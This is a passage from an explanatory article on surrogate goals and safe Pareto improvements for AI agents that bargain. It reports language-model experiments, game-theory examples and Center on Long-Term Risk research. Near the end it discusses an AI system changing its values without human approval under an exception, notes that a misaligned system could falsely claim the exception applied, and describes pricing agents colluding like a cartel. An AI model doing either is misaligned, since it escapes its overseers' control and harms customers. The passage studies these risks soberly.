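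Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could hold such a goal. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, and a procedure with three separate prompts came close:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
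2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The fresh conversation matters because a model might refuse the threat more often if its context showed that the threat was harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

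These results show that an agent can respond to the two threats in nearly the same way. The experiment didn't test whether a threatener would choose the harmless one, because no opponent had to choose. Alice will switch only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about the burned money, and she can't easily check that. Surrogate goals also don't reduce the concessions that threats extract.

### Safe Pareto improvements

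A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who can either send an army to demand the desert or use the army only to defend existing territory.

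| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the random equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in four, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country's average payoff is 0.75.

The countries could instead tell their representatives not to use the armies, and to treat a clash between their demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain in the same way, and their demands still clash one time in 16. But the clash is now worth 1 to each country instead of −3, which raises the average to 1.0. The countries don't need to know how often the demands will clash, because every outcome is at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

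Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to a rival that sent its army. AI agents may suit this arrangement better than human representatives, since a principal can at least try to set what an agent cares about.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a variant called renegotiation, in which programs bargain as they normally would but replace the result with a better one if they fail to coordinate. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values. Another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands but agree that if the demands clash, they will fight without the device.

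Outsiders can even pay for the improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of chicken in which each driver dares one time in six, so they crash one time in 36. A crash leaves them 24 worse off in total than any other outcome. The drivers agree to make their choices with tokens. If both tokens mean "dare", they avoid the crash but pay 24 to an investor. They lose as much as they would have in a crash, so they have the same reasons to be careful. The right to that payment is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, to the investor, who buys it in advance, and the drivers split the money.

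All these schemes depend on binding agreements, which rivals may be unable to verify beforehand. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks at promises whose breach the other side can detect from what happens, such as a promise not to use certain moves. Such promises would suit agents whose code nobody else can read, provided that detecting a breach afterwards isn't too late.

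The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, so they face the bargaining problem again. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 experiments suggest that allowing payments makes this disagreement harder to settle. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a party can accept whichever improvement the other prefers and will often still gain.

Protection from the worst outcome may also tempt a principal to demand more. If the countries no longer fear war, each might tell its representative to demand the desert more often. Each would expect this of the other and refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is looking for arrangements in which joining doesn't change anyone's demands, but a rival would have to check what an agent would have demanded without the arrangement. That would be very difficult with a language model, because its answers can change with a few words in the prompt.

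An improvement for the parties can also be bad for everyone else. If two companies' pricing agents simulated a price war instead of fighting one, the companies would gain, but their customers would lose the low prices, and regulators might reasonably treat the arrangement as a cartel.

Rules about human control can also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a hypothetical case in which developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, but a war has left nobody to ask. The agenda suggests an exception, which would need careful wording because a badly aligned system could claim that it applied. Current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, according to the same agenda, so for now people would have to work out these arrangements before their agents meet.
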